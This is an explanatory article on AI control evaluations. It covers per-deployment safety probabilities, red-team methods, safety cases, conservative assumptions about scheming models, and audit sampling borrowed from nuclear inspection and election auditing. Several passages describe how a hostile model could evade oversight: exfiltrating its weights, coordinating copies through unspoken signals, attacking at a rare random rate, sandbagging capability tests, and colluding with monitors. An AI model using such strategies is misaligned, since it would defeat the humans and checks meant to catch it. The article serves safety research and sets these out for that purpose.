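# Per-deployment safety probability in AI control evaluations

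## What the safety probability of a deployment is

AI control is the part of AI safety research that studies how to use AI systems whose good intentions nobody has been able to verify. Companies give such systems large amounts of real work, especially writing software, and a system capable of doing that work may also be capable of using it to cause serious damage. Control researchers call such a system an untrusted model. They study safeguards such as automatic monitors, limits on what the system can access, and human review of some of its output. A control evaluation tests those safeguards on the assumption that the system is working against them. A red team plays the hostile system and tries to get something harmful past the safeguards. Researchers often report the result as the probability that no catastrophe happens during an entire planned deployment.

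### Alignment and control

A capable AI system can be safe because it does not try to cause harm (alignment) or because it would fail if it tried (control). Redwood Research's essay *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* presents these as two lines of defence against scheming, which is an AI system's covert pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. If a developer has worked on both, scheming causes a catastrophe only if both fail.

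A bank tries to hire honest cashiers, and it also counts the tills every night. If counting the tills works, it works even when a cashier is dishonest, and the bank can check that it works without knowing what its cashiers intend. Control researchers hope for safeguards on AI systems with the same advantages.

Control also differs from inability. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) uses "inability" only for systems that could not cause a catastrophe even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A control argument covers systems that could. The paper's example is a system that could develop a weapon of mass destruction with unrestricted internet access but cannot do so under the monitoring in place, so the argument holds only while that monitoring remains.

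### Why an average score is not enough

Many tests of AI systems produce averages, such as the share of tasks that a system gets right. Averages work well for faults that people can tolerate and repair. If a system writes clumsy code in one task out of a hundred, someone rewrites it, and 99% fairly describes how useful the system is.

The share of tasks a system completes safely is a poor measure of safety when a single failure can cause a catastrophe. Suppose a hostile system tries to copy its own weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, to a server outside the company. It needs to succeed only once, and doing the other 999 tasks properly does not reduce the harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) uses the theft of a dangerous model's weights as its example of a catastrophe that might take only a short run of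 actions. The paper adds that a deployed system may take so many actions that paying trusted people to review every one would be impractical.

Redwood Research has pointed out that a model might misbehave too rarely for ordinary testing to detect and still cause a catastrophe once it has enough opportunities in real use. The measure therefore has to include the number of opportunities.

### The terms

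A task is one unit of work for an AI system, such as writing one piece of software. A deployment is a fixed set of tasks that one system does under one set of safeguards. A catastrophe is an outcome that the developer has declared intolerable in advance. The per-deployment safety probability, S, is the probability that no catastrophe occurs during the deployment. *Control Evaluations*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, instead uses 1 − S, described as the likelihood that a model trying its hardest to cause harm succeeds, which developers can cap over the deployment's lifetime.

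S depends on which outcomes are defined in advance as catastrophes. Clymer and colleagues mean devastation on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sets a much lower threshold in a trial argument for a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code. For that company, a loss above $10 million, a single death or more than one casualty is unacceptable. The same agent doing the same work would have a lower S under the robot maker's definition because more outcomes count, so a figure for S is not much use without its definition of catastrophe.

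Barrett and colleagues also count harm over the lifetime of the robots that contain the agent's code. A deployment can therefore fail long after its last task because of a fault already in the code.

S is also blunt about quantity. One catastrophe and five catastrophes are the same failure, and a near miss is a success.

### The formula

Let p be the probability that a single task leads to catastrophe with the safeguards running. The probability that the task passes without one is then 1 − p. If a deployment has N tasks, if every task carries the same p, and if what happens in one task has no bearing on any other, the probabilities multiply:

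S = (1 − p)^N

For small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, which gives a handier version:

S ≈ e^(−Np)

Np is the expected number of tasks that lead to catastrophe. When Np is small, S is roughly 1 − Np, so the risk of the deployment is about the risk of one task times the number of tasks.

Suppose a company gives an AI system 1,000 programming tasks in one month. Its trusted reviewers have time to check 20 of them closely, so its audit budget is 20 audits. If the company wants the safety probability S to be 99%, the risk per task p can be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/1000), or about 1 in 100,000.

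| Risk per task (p) | Expected catastrophic tasks in 1,000 (Np) | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | below 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

In the second row, even a system that avoids catastrophe on 99.9% of its tasks would more likely than not cause at least one catastrophe over the month.

Real tasks differ in risk. Changing the code that decides who may log in is riskier than correcting a spelling mistake in a manual. The formula still works fairly well if the sum of the individual risks replaces Np, but a few dangerous tasks can use up all the allowed risk. Ten tasks at 1 in 1,000 each bring S down to 99% even if the other 990 carry no risk. The assumption that tasks are independent is harder to defend, since a single flaw in a monitor may be exploitable in every task.

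### What has to stay fixed

S is specific to a deployment's number of tasks, audit budget and setting. If any of these changes, the old value no longer applies, even if the AI system is the same.

S falls as the number of tasks rises. With p still at 1 in 100,000, S is 98% for 2,000 tasks and about 90% for 10,000. To keep S at 99% over 10,000 tasks, the company would have to reduce p to about 1 in a million. S depends on the number of tasks rather than the length of the deployment, so a company that does two months of work in one month doubles its exposure for that month. Clymer and colleagues define their threshold over a "deployment window" of a stated length. They say extending the window should require a new assessment, much as operators in other industries must renew their certificates.

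The audit budget affects S through p, which depends on the safeguards as well as the model. A harmful act has to get past the safeguards before it does any damage, and the reviewers are part of those safeguards. Clymer and colleagues therefore treat the people who review flagged outputs as part of the system under assessment. If the company halves its audits from 20 to 10, p may well rise. If it keeps 20 audits and doubles the work to 2,000 tasks, reviewers see 1% of the work instead of 2%, so S can fall because of both the larger N and a larger p.

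The setting covers everything else: the model version, the software around it, its permissions and the kind of work it gets. Barrett and colleagues specify their fictional company's agent by model version, permissions and scaffold (the software through which a model uses tools). Their argument covers updates during its three-month window only if the company revalidates any new configuration before the agent regains the right to merge code into the product. Even upgrading the same model by one version requires revalidation.

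Barrett and colleagues also tried to borrow an existing argument. Google DeepMind had argued that scheming by its model could not lead to severe harm in deployments inside Google. They found this of limited use to a customer, in part because it relied on Google's own oversight, which the customer does not get with the model. The harm thresholds also differed, since reviewers had taken "severe" to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times the robot maker's limit.

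### A probability given a hostile system

In a control evaluation the red team is hostile from the start. The resulting S is therefore usually conditional: it is the probability of no catastrophe *given* that the system is trying to cause one. Balesni and colleagues show where such a figure belongs by splitting the risk from scheming into factors, where the upright bar means "given that":

P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(catastrophe | will scheme)

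Control evidence bears only on the last factor, which is 1% in the running example if S is 99%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of the system scheming at all is 1 in 10. The overall risk of catastrophe from scheming would then be 1 in 1,000, and the overall chance of avoiding one would be 99.9%. Because 99% and 99.9% both describe the same month of work, anyone quoting one of them needs to say which it is.

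The conditional figure is more common because so little evidence supports the 1 in 10. Balesni and colleagues regard the science of alignment as too immature to be the main basis for a safety argument. Leaving out the first two factors amounts to setting them to 1, which overstates the risk from scheming unless the system is hostile. That seems acceptable, since it avoids having to guess their values.

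The risk figure conditional on a hostile system is not an upper bound on every kind of risk, because a well-meaning system or its users can still make a terrible mistake. Barrett and colleagues start from an overall limit of 1 in 10,000 over three months. They assign half of it to harms that involve human malice and split the rest evenly between mistakes and scheming, which leaves each with a quarter of the total, or 1 in 40,000. The formula is also slightly less realistic for a hostile system, because such a system can choose when to act. Giving every task the same p is then more a convenience for calculation than a description of what the system would do.

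### Safety cases

A figure like S fits most naturally in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use under stated conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the claim to a given context. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. The system is considered unsafe until the argument is convincing. Buhl and colleagues list four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In the running example, "S is at least 99%" would be the objective, the red team's results would be part of the evidence, and the 1,000 tasks, the 20 audits and the setting would make up the scope. Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases, though critics in those industries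 say they give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well the method works, although most practitioners think it does.

AI companies have only begun to adopt the practice. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Those guidelines do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It also made a control argument, without calling it one, by writing that during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and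 on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments).

A number in a safety case is only as reliable as its derivation, and so far the derivations are weak. Barrett and colleagues list the lack of any derivation for their 1 in 10,000 figure among the open objections to their own draft, which does not yet claim that the agent is safe to deploy. Balesni and colleagues find the split into factors helpful for organising the reasoning, but expect that numerical estimates from current methods would very likely be miscalibrated. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* describes how its author used to think that a red team, safeguards and some computing power would yield a reliable bound on risk more or less mechanically, but came to believe that every step involves judgement calls, starting with which tasks to test.

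## The case for measuring safety over one fixed deployment

Control researchers know that their figures rest on judgement, but they use them because other arguments that a capable AI system is safe tend to depend on knowing the system's goals, which are even harder to measure. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, has argued for control in essays and talks, and has also published several doubts about it.

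### Testing ability instead of intentions

Suppose a company watches its new programming system for a month and sees nothing wrong. A friendly system would produce that result, but so would a hostile one that suspected someone was watching. Redwood Research considers this the basic problem with evaluating alignment, because the system may be faking any behaviour that researchers observe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) goes further and argues that passing a safety test may itself be evidence of deception. This is true in a limited sense, because a pass makes clumsy hostile systems less likely, and so makes both friendly systems and skilful hostile ones somewhat more likely.

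More sophisticated experiments have the same problem. In one of Redwood's examples, a researcher tests whether training a model to be honest about some subjects makes it honest about its own misdeeds. She trains the model to misbehave, then trains it to be honest about something else and asks what it did. A model that was scheming from the start might confess to convince her that honesty training works.

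Ability is easier to test because the company can choose a particular harmful task, such as writing code with a flaw that reviewers miss, and count how often the system succeeds. A hostile system might do badly on purpose, so researchers first train it on good examples and reward it for success. In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Shlegeris describes two ways this can go wrong. If the system still manages to hold back, the test understates its ability. If the training teaches it a skill it did not have, the test overstates its ability, which is the better error for a safety estimate. Researchers guard against overstating by using many varied tasks and keeping the test tasks separate from the training ones.

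Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures including compliance with their specifications. But compliance is observed behaviour, so Redwood's problem applies to it too. Even this fairly optimistic article concludes that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

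### What the fixed deployment adds

To turn a success rate on harmful tasks into a safety claim, an evaluator also needs to know how many chances the system gets. Clymer and colleagues therefore state their example limit, a 0.1% probability of catastrophe, for one deployment window.

In *AI Control Safety Cases*, a talk about work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Korbak sketches how a company might support a claim of this kind. The company has an AI agent doing internal software work and wants to claim that the probability of the agent leaking confidential data to the internet is at most 1%. A blue team builds the safeguards. A red team works out attacks, asks for tasks that offer a real opportunity to carry them out, and prepares models that will attempt them. The company runs a small trial deployment with those models and then scales the result up to the size of the real deployment.

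The scaled-up figure is an upper bound only if the company deploys the same safeguards it tested, the red team is as effective as a real schemer would be, and the extrapolation is cautious. The extrapolation also requires a known deployment size to scale up to.

A safety argument is hard to check when it doesn't clearly define the deployment it covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review, led by Stephen Barrett, of Google DeepMind's published argument about scheming. The reviewers thought the argument unusually explicit by industry standards, but they could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail. They also had to supply their own definition of severe harm. They asked for a stated period of validity because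 the argument relied on the system lacking certain abilities, some of which DeepMind was trying to improve. A control argument with the same gaps would be just as hard to check as this inability argument. A claim about 1,000 specified tasks would at least make clear which deployment it covers.

### Splitting the risk by hostility

The argument for testing ability has a simple mathematical form:

P(catastrophe from hostility) = P(hostile) × P(catastrophe | hostile)

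This is a shorter version of the split by Balesni and colleagues. It combines the chance that the system can scheme and the chance that it will scheme into one factor. The two factors can be multiplied even if they are not independent, because the second is conditional on the first.

Suppose a company believes there is a 10% chance that its system is hostile. Its red team finds that a hostile system would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe during the deployment. The risk from hostility is then 10% × 5% = 0.5%. The 5% comes from experiments, but the 10% is more or less a guess.

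Shlegeris (2024), in *AI Control*, describes control as reducing the risk from misalignment "by assuming misalignment", which amounts to setting the first factor to 1. The company would then report 5%, meaning that hostility adds at most 5% to the risk of this deployment, however likely hostility is. It would not be claiming that its system is hostile or that the actual risk is 5%.

| P(hostile) | P(catastrophe given hostile) | Risk from hostility |
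|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

This caution can require much stronger safeguards. If the company's limit is 1%, it meets the limit only when it counts the 10% guess. Without the guess, it would have to make its safeguards five times as effective.

Redwood Research does not always insist on setting the first factor, the probability of scheming, to 1. In one of its examples, a 10% chance of scheming and a 10% chance of catastrophe given scheming combine to a 1% risk. It also expects that systems useful enough to transform safety research will be too capable to score very well on the most conservative tests. For those systems, some of the reassurance would have to come from evidence that they are not scheming.

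The second factor is also less certain than a test result suggests. If a control evaluation gives a figure below 1%, Redwood thinks the actual risk given scheming is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation may have failed. With a 10% chance of scheming, that makes the overall risk 0.5% to 2% instead of 0.1%. Assuming that the model is scheming therefore does not make up for a red team that misses the best attack, and showing that test results carry over to real use takes separate evidence.

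The factors can also change together. Shlegeris points out that training against scheming may mostly remove the incompetent schemers. Suppose the 10% chance of hostility consists of an 8% chance of a clumsy hostile system, which would cause a catastrophe 1% of the time, and a 2% chance of a skilful one, which would do so 21% of the time. A hostile system would then cause a catastrophe 5% of the time on average, and the total risk would be 0.5%, as before. If training turned all the clumsy hostile systems into friendly ones, a company that kept using its old 5% would report a risk of 2% × 5% = 0.1%. The true risk would be 2% × 21% = 0.42%, only slightly below the original 0.5%. This invented example shows one reason to have the red team play the skilful system from the beginning.

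### Assuming a capable opponent

The skilful system in Redwood's work has a good many advantages. In the Redwood Research essay on conservative assumptions, Shlegeris lists them roughly as follows:

- It tries to get round the safeguards all the time.
- It is very good at planning how to do so, and leaves no readable trace of the planning.
- All its copies can follow one coordinated strategy.
- It knows exactly which safeguards the company uses.
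- It knows a lot about the kinds of task it will receive.
- Its copies can settle on the same signal without discussing it, as two friends who have lost each other might both go to the station clock.
- It can misbehave at random at exactly the rate it chooses, such as once in 10,000 tasks.

Shlegeris defends these assumptions by arguing that each is plausible, and that safeguards which work against an opponent with all of these abilities should also work against one that lacks some of them. He does not think that most of the risk comes from situations where all the assumptions hold.

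A model could learn about the safeguards from news reports and research papers in its training data. The company might also teach it about internal systems to improve its work. Shlegeris thinks a very clever person who knows some mathematics and game theory could often find a near-optimal strategy against these safeguards in under an hour. He is much less sure whether systems at the level of top human experts would be good at coordinating without communication. However, one copy might manage to pass another something as short as a password.

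Most of these abilities are also hard to test. If researchers train a model to misbehave once in 10,000 tasks, it will probably learn to, and they will not find out whether it could already do so before the training. It is simpler to assume that it could.

Computer security has a similar rule, named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". The security researcher Steven Bellovin relays a former official's account that people at the US National Security Agency assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin. The rule keeps designers from relying on a secret they cannot be sure of keeping.

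In a control evaluation, the red team is allowed to study typical tasks, practise against the monitor and calculate how often to attack. It is not allowed to see the specific tasks used in the test, which are the closest equivalent to a key. Shlegeris admits that the comparison is imperfect, since a company can probably keep more secret from its AI systems than the United States could from the Soviet Union.

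*AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (Shlegeris, 2025) also compares AI systems to insider threats, employees who may be working against their employer, like the dishonest bank cashier. A red team has some advantages over a deployed AI system. It can spend weeks on an attack, get help from other AI systems and try again when it fails, while the deployed system may have little time to think and no safe way to practise.

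### A standard for regulators

Much of Shlegeris's early enthusiasm for control came from the hope that regulators could use it. A regulator could specify one procedure in which a red team does its best to cause a catastrophe and someone counts how often it succeeds. If developers could instead argue that their model is bad at coordinating, or does not know about the safeguards, the regulator would have to judge separate and fairly unclear evidence for each claim. A developer could also run several weak experiments and report only the ones that came out well, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone.

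Clymer and colleagues likewise advise regulators to turn general guidelines into hard standards where they can. Their example is an aviation rule that a navigation system must locate the aircraft to within 10 nautical miles with a specified reliability. A minimum value of S for a stated deployment against an agreed red team would be a similar standard. They also recommend that independent experts write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case. For this to work, both cases must address the same deployment.

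Shlegeris now thinks the procedure is less simple than he had hoped. Someone still has to decide which models to trust as monitors, and he suspects that "trusted" may not be a robust enough category when it matters. Conversely, the estimate could be too pessimistic if a red team used automated searches to find tricks that no real system would come up with.

### Where the method is not conservative

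In its evaluations, Redwood assumes the worst about how well a hostile system plans, but measures how well it carries out the plan. In an early experiment, Redwood's stand-in for a hostile system sometimes wrote harmful code that got past every safeguard. Redwood measured how often such code got through and used the proportion as its estimate of risk. If it had also assumed the worst about execution, it would have put safety at zero, since a successful attack clearly existed.

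Redwood Research's essay gives a practical reason for limiting the evaluation to one fixed deployment: any plan has to be less than fully conservative somewhere. Many people who worry about AI would prefer that companies not build or deploy any very capable model that might plausibly be dangerous. Shlegeris accepts that this policy is more cautious, but he prefers control because he thinks companies and governments are more likely to adopt it. He also regrets the name "control evaluation" and has proposed the more accurate but more cumbersome "black-box plan-conservative control evaluation".

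The method is not meant for systems far beyond human ability. Shlegeris expects such systems eventually, but thinks that dangerous, useful and still controllable ones will come first. Korbak explains that the estimate would fail for a superintelligent system because a human red team cannot find attacks that only such a system could think of. The red team could ask another powerful AI system for help, but that system might also be scheming and withhold its best ideas. The red team's success rate would then no longer be an upper bound, so control is at best a temporary measure.

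### Safeguards that the worst case undervalues

A company that judges safeguards only by their worst-case performance may neglect cheap ones that would probably help, such as untrusted monitoring, where a copy of the model reviews the model's work. This review does little if the copies collude perfectly, but it may work very well if they are unable or unwilling to collude. Redwood Research's essay concedes this, and also counts some methods of examining a model's internals and some attempts to provoke bad behaviour before deployment as undervalued safeguards.

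Choosing safeguards by their worst case could leave a company with nearly twice the risk of the alternative. For example, a company with a 5% risk might be able to add only one more safeguard. Safeguard A lowers the risk to 4% in every case. Safeguard B lowers it to 1% if the models do not collude, but does nothing if they do. A looks better in the worst case, where the risk is 4% with A and 5% with B. But if there is a 70% chance that the models will not collude, the expected risk with B is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2%, compared with 4% with A.

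Shlegeris replies that researchers working on dangerously capable models should spend most of their time on the conservative assumptions and then give these other safeguards some ad hoc extra weight. That is sensible, but it brings back the kind of judgement that the method was supposed to avoid. It works better if the company chooses safeguards by their expected benefit and uses the worst-case figure only to decide whether the deployment is safe enough. The figure would then leave out B's benefit, but it would not make the deployment look safer than it is. With a small budget the conflict remains, because money spent on B does not improve the figure that a regulator sees.

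Korbak's answer is more systematic. He agrees that preparing for the best attacks known to humans is excessive for early systems, and he wants red teams to be only slightly stronger than the model they imitate. If a model forms bad goals only in response to something it reads while working, the red team could write prompts but not retrain the model. Red teams would get more freedom as models improved. This should produce tighter estimates and cheaper safeguards, which companies may be more willing to adopt. But the company must first establish what its model cannot do, and Shlegeris thinks that, without substantial advances in research, nobody will be able to measure several of the relevant abilities with much confidence.

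### Shlegeris's later doubts

Shlegeris thinks about half of control research should make the conservative assumptions. He would like other researchers to work on models that are too muddled to satisfy all of these assumptions, because the earliest catastrophic risks may come from such models.

He also wrote in the Redwood Research essay that he had become less enthusiastic about the assumptions over the previous year. A major advantage of the assumptions is that they lead to a safety case outsiders can follow, but he no longer thought AI companies were very likely to produce one. If companies had to show that their work carried less than a 1% risk of AI takeover, he would find it reasonable to hold them to every assumption on his list. He did not expect this to happen, and thought it more than 50% likely that, if AI surpassed human abilities within five years, no leading company would be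 following a plan clearly shown to keep catastrophic risk below 1% a year. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that researchers now knew of perhaps 40 fairly easy measures that would together remove much of the problem, but he had "updated drastically downward" on how many companies had the time or appetite to carry out.

What companies have done since partly supports his doubts. OpenAI has started to use safety cases, which counts against him a little, although Balesni and colleagues note that a safety case does not have to contain a numerical estimate. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument could not tell whether it had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research. Barrett and colleagues found in 2026 that the developers of the most advanced models do not give customers safety cases for those models, which customers could use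 to build their own control arguments.

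## How a limited number of audits can bound the risk

A company making a control argument would have to rely partly on human reviewers, who in the running example can audit only 20 of 1,000 tasks. Arms inspectors, nuclear inspectors and election officials have faced the same problem for decades and have worked out fairly precisely what a few checks can establish. If only one task is bad, 20 random audits will almost certainly miss it. But if the company chooses well which tasks to audit and ends the deployment as soon as it catches a harmful attempt, it can limit the total risk, however long the deployment was meant to run.

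### Random sampling

Suppose that d of the N tasks in a deployment are bad, in the sense that each contains a harmful act, and that reviewers choose k tasks at random. Write C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k tasks out of N. Of these choices, C(N − d, k) include no bad task at all, so the chance of auditing at least one bad task is

P = 1 − C(N − d, k) / C(N, k)

With one bad task this is simply k/N, the share of the work that reviewers see.

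| Bad tasks among 1,000 | Chance that 20 random audits include one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 950 |
| 10 | 18% | 258 |
| 100 | 88% | 29 |

Random audits are therefore much better at catching repeated sabotage than a single act. If a system sabotaged a tenth of its work, reviewers would probably find some of the sabotage. If it committed sabotage only once, they would have a 2% chance of finding it, and doubling the budget to 40 audits would only raise that to 4%.

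A clean result is also weak evidence. Twenty clean random audits rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates of bad tasks above about 14%, because at that rate 20 audits would still miss every bad task about one time in twenty. The company's target of S = 99% allows a catastrophe in about one task in 100,000, a rate far lower than 14%.

The advantage of the 2% figure is that it holds whatever the bad task looks like. If the audited tasks are chosen truly at random, an opponent who knows that the company audits 2% of the work still cannot tell which tasks it will audit.

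### Why nuclear inspectors can use samples

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors cannot measure every container in a large store, so they measure a random sample. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* gives the IAEA's definition of detection probability: the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to add up to a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material that a country would need for a bomb. The usual formula for the sample size n is

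n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

where β is the chance of missing every defect that the inspectors are willing to accept.

Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers, each with 7.5 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. The significant quantity for this material is 75 kg, so a diverter would have to empty ten containers. If the inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing all ten, the approximate formula tells them to inspect 259 containers, and the exact calculation gives 258, as in the table above. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact method never reduces the sample by more than three items in any case that matters for safeguards.

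The inspectors need to open only 259 containers because one container is not enough for a bomb. If it were, they would have to open 950. An AI developer usually can't rely on a similar fact, because a single task may be enough for a catastrophe. If the developer could arrange its work so that a catastrophe required ten bad tasks, its random audits would be about nine times as effective.

The IAEA's thresholds are also partly a matter of policy. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how an advisory group considered them for several years before proposing values in 1977 for the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the probability of a false alarm. A company has to make the same sort of policy choice when it defines a catastrophe and sets a minimum value for S.

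The sample size also depends on what counts as a defect. The ten empty containers are easy to recognise. If the same 75 kg were missing in small amounts from many containers, an inspector would be more likely to pick a defective container but less likely to recognise it. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* names equal diversion as one of the basic assumptions behind the detection formula. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, derived sample sizes for which the detection probability depends only on the total amount falsified, not on how it is spread. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* tested the assumption of equal defects, and the results suggested that measurements of partial defects are more complicated than the standard models allow.

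A sample also covers only what is on the inspector's list, so even a perfect sample of declared containers would not reveal a secret plant. *Inspection games in arms control* mentions the perceived failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea among the problems that have occupied the field since 1985. To look for undeclared material, the IAEA uses other methods, such as wiping surfaces with clean cloth and testing the cloth for traces of uranium or plutonium. An AI developer's audits likewise miss anything the system does that does not appear in the work sent for review.

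### Why election officials can use samples

Election officials can often confirm a result by checking a small sample of paper ballots. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw ballots at random until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, and if it never is, they count every ballot by hand. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) treats such an audit as a statistical test of the hypothesis that the reported winner did not win. The risk limit is an upper bound on the chance that the audit confirms a wrong result.

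Suppose the reported winner of a two-candidate election got no more than half the votes. The chance that ten random ballots are all for that candidate is then at most 1 in 2^10, or about 0.1%. If officials draw ten ballots and all are for the reported winner, they can therefore stop with a risk limit of 0.1%. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) gives an example with ten candidates, where 90% of ballots are for one of them and the rest contain no vote. Officials would need only about 19 ballots on average for the same risk limit.

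Checking 19 ballots can confirm the winner of a landslide election, while 20 audits have a 2% chance of finding one bad task. A large majority shows up in almost any small sample of ballots. An election audit does not need to find a single altered ballot, because one ballot hardly ever changes who won.

Close elections take much more work. Rivest (2017), in *ClipAudit*, proposed a simple rule: if a sampled ballots are for the reported winner and b are for the opponent, stop when

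a − b ≥ t × √(a + b)

and otherwise keep drawing until no ballots are left. Officials fix the constant t in advance from the number of ballots cast and the risk limit. If t were 3, say, a unanimous sample would be enough after 9 ballots. A sample that split 60 to 40 would need 225, and one that split 51 to 49 would need 22,500.

A rule for expanding the audit matters more than the size of the first sample. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) criticised audit laws for focusing on how many ballots to check first. An audit limits the risk only if it guarantees a known minimum chance of a full hand count whenever the result is wrong. By this standard, a fixed budget of 20 audits with no rule for expanding it does not limit the risk. A company could add such a rule, but to confirm with a 5% risk limit that *none* of its 1,000 tasks was bad, it would have to check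 at least 950 of them.

Election officials can also hold back the result until they have finished the audit. A company gets the same protection only if it audits work before using it. If harmful code goes live on Monday and a reviewer finds it on Friday, the audit may be too late to prevent any harm.

### Aiming the audits

A company can do much better than auditing at random if it can estimate which tasks are more likely to be bad. Suppose an automated monitor reads all 1,000 tasks, ranks them by how suspicious they seem and passes the top 20 to the reviewers. If the monitor has a 60% chance of placing a bad task in the top 20, the chance that reviewers audit that task rises from 2% to 60%. The company would have to audit 600 tasks at random to match that.

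The drawback is that someone has to measure the 60%, whereas the 2% comes from arithmetic. The measurement may be much too favourable if the red team misses the kind of task the monitor misjudges, or if the monitor shares the flaws of the system it reviews.

Whether an audit catches a bad task depends on how many honest tasks the monitor ranks above it, so a percentile alone can mislead. If the monitor scores a bad task as more suspicious than 98% of honest ones, about 20 honest tasks out of 1,000 would still rank higher, and the bad task would just miss the audit. With 2,000 tasks and the same audit budget, about 40 honest tasks would rank higher.

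Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove a similar result for the design of materials and neural networks. Designers there use a cheap model to pick the most promising of many candidates, and expensive experiments to measure how good a candidate is. Even if random checks show that the model badly overrates only a few candidates, its top choice out of N can be up to about N times as likely to be badly overrated as a random candidate, because overrating moves a candidate up the ranking. With 1,000 candidates, random checks would take roughly 100,000 experiments to show that the top choice fails at most 1% of the time. Ma and Zhao therefore recommend auditing the whole workflow. If designers let the model choose from a full set each time and test only its choice, a few hundred experiments are enough.

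Their advice applies fairly well to AI control, although they were writing about a different subject. The red team should put a bad task into a full batch of 1,000, run the whole ranking and check whether the task ends up in the top 20. If it does in 60 out of 100 such trials, the true rate for that kind of task is probably between 50% and 70%.

Keeping a few random audits as well seems sensible. If the company picks 5 of its 20 audits at random, it has a 41% chance of auditing at least one of 100 bad tasks that the monitor overlooks completely. The only drawback is that the tasks ranked 16th to 20th are no longer sure to be audited.

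### A ceiling on repeated attempts

Over a long deployment, a hostile system might make many attempts to cause harm. A stopping rule limits the total risk from these attempts.

Suppose each attempt causes a catastrophe with probability s, leads to a catch with probability c, and otherwise changes nothing. Suppose also that a catch ends the deployment. The first attempt succeeds with probability s. A second attempt happens only if the first neither succeeded nor led to a catch, which has probability 1 − s − c. The chance that the second attempt takes place and succeeds is therefore s × (1 − s − c), and each later attempt adds a term smaller by the same factor. The total is

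s × [1 + (1 − s − c) + (1 − s − c)² + …] = s / (s + c)

The risk cannot exceed this value, even if the attempts never stop. With s = 1% and c = 20%, the limit is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

| Attempts | Risk if a catch ends the deployment | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | over 99.9% |

The formula models which comes first, a catch or a catastrophe. An attempt that leads to neither only delays the outcome, so the ceiling depends on the ratio of c to s, not their size. If both were halved, the ceiling would still be 4.8%, but it would take more attempts to get near it.

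The probabilities do not have to stay constant either. If each attempt is at least 20 times as likely to lead to a catch as to a catastrophe, whatever has happened before, the risk of catastrophe is still at most 1 in 21.

A ceiling of 4.8% means S is at least 95.2%, which falls well short of the company's 99%. Guaranteeing 99% would require catches to be 99 times as likely as catastrophes. With s = 1%, c would have to be 99%, so every attempt would end in a catch or a catastrophe. Reducing s is more realistic. With c = 20%, the company would need s to be about 0.2%.

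The ceiling depends heavily on which tasks are audited. Suppose s is 1% and reviewers recognise every bad task they see. With 20 random audits, c is 2% and the ceiling is 1/3, or 33%. Choosing the audits by the monitor's ranking raises c to 60% and lowers the ceiling to 1/61, or 1.6%.

The result depends on the stopping rule, since restarting the system after a catch gives it another chance to succeed before it is caught again. It also assumes that undetected failures have no lasting effect. If each failed attempt did a little lasting damage, later attempts would start from a better position and s would rise. The company must also maintain c through the last task. If the reviewers use all 20 audits in the first two weeks of the month, c may fall to almost zero for the rest of the month, and the ceiling would no longer hold.

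### Inspection as a game

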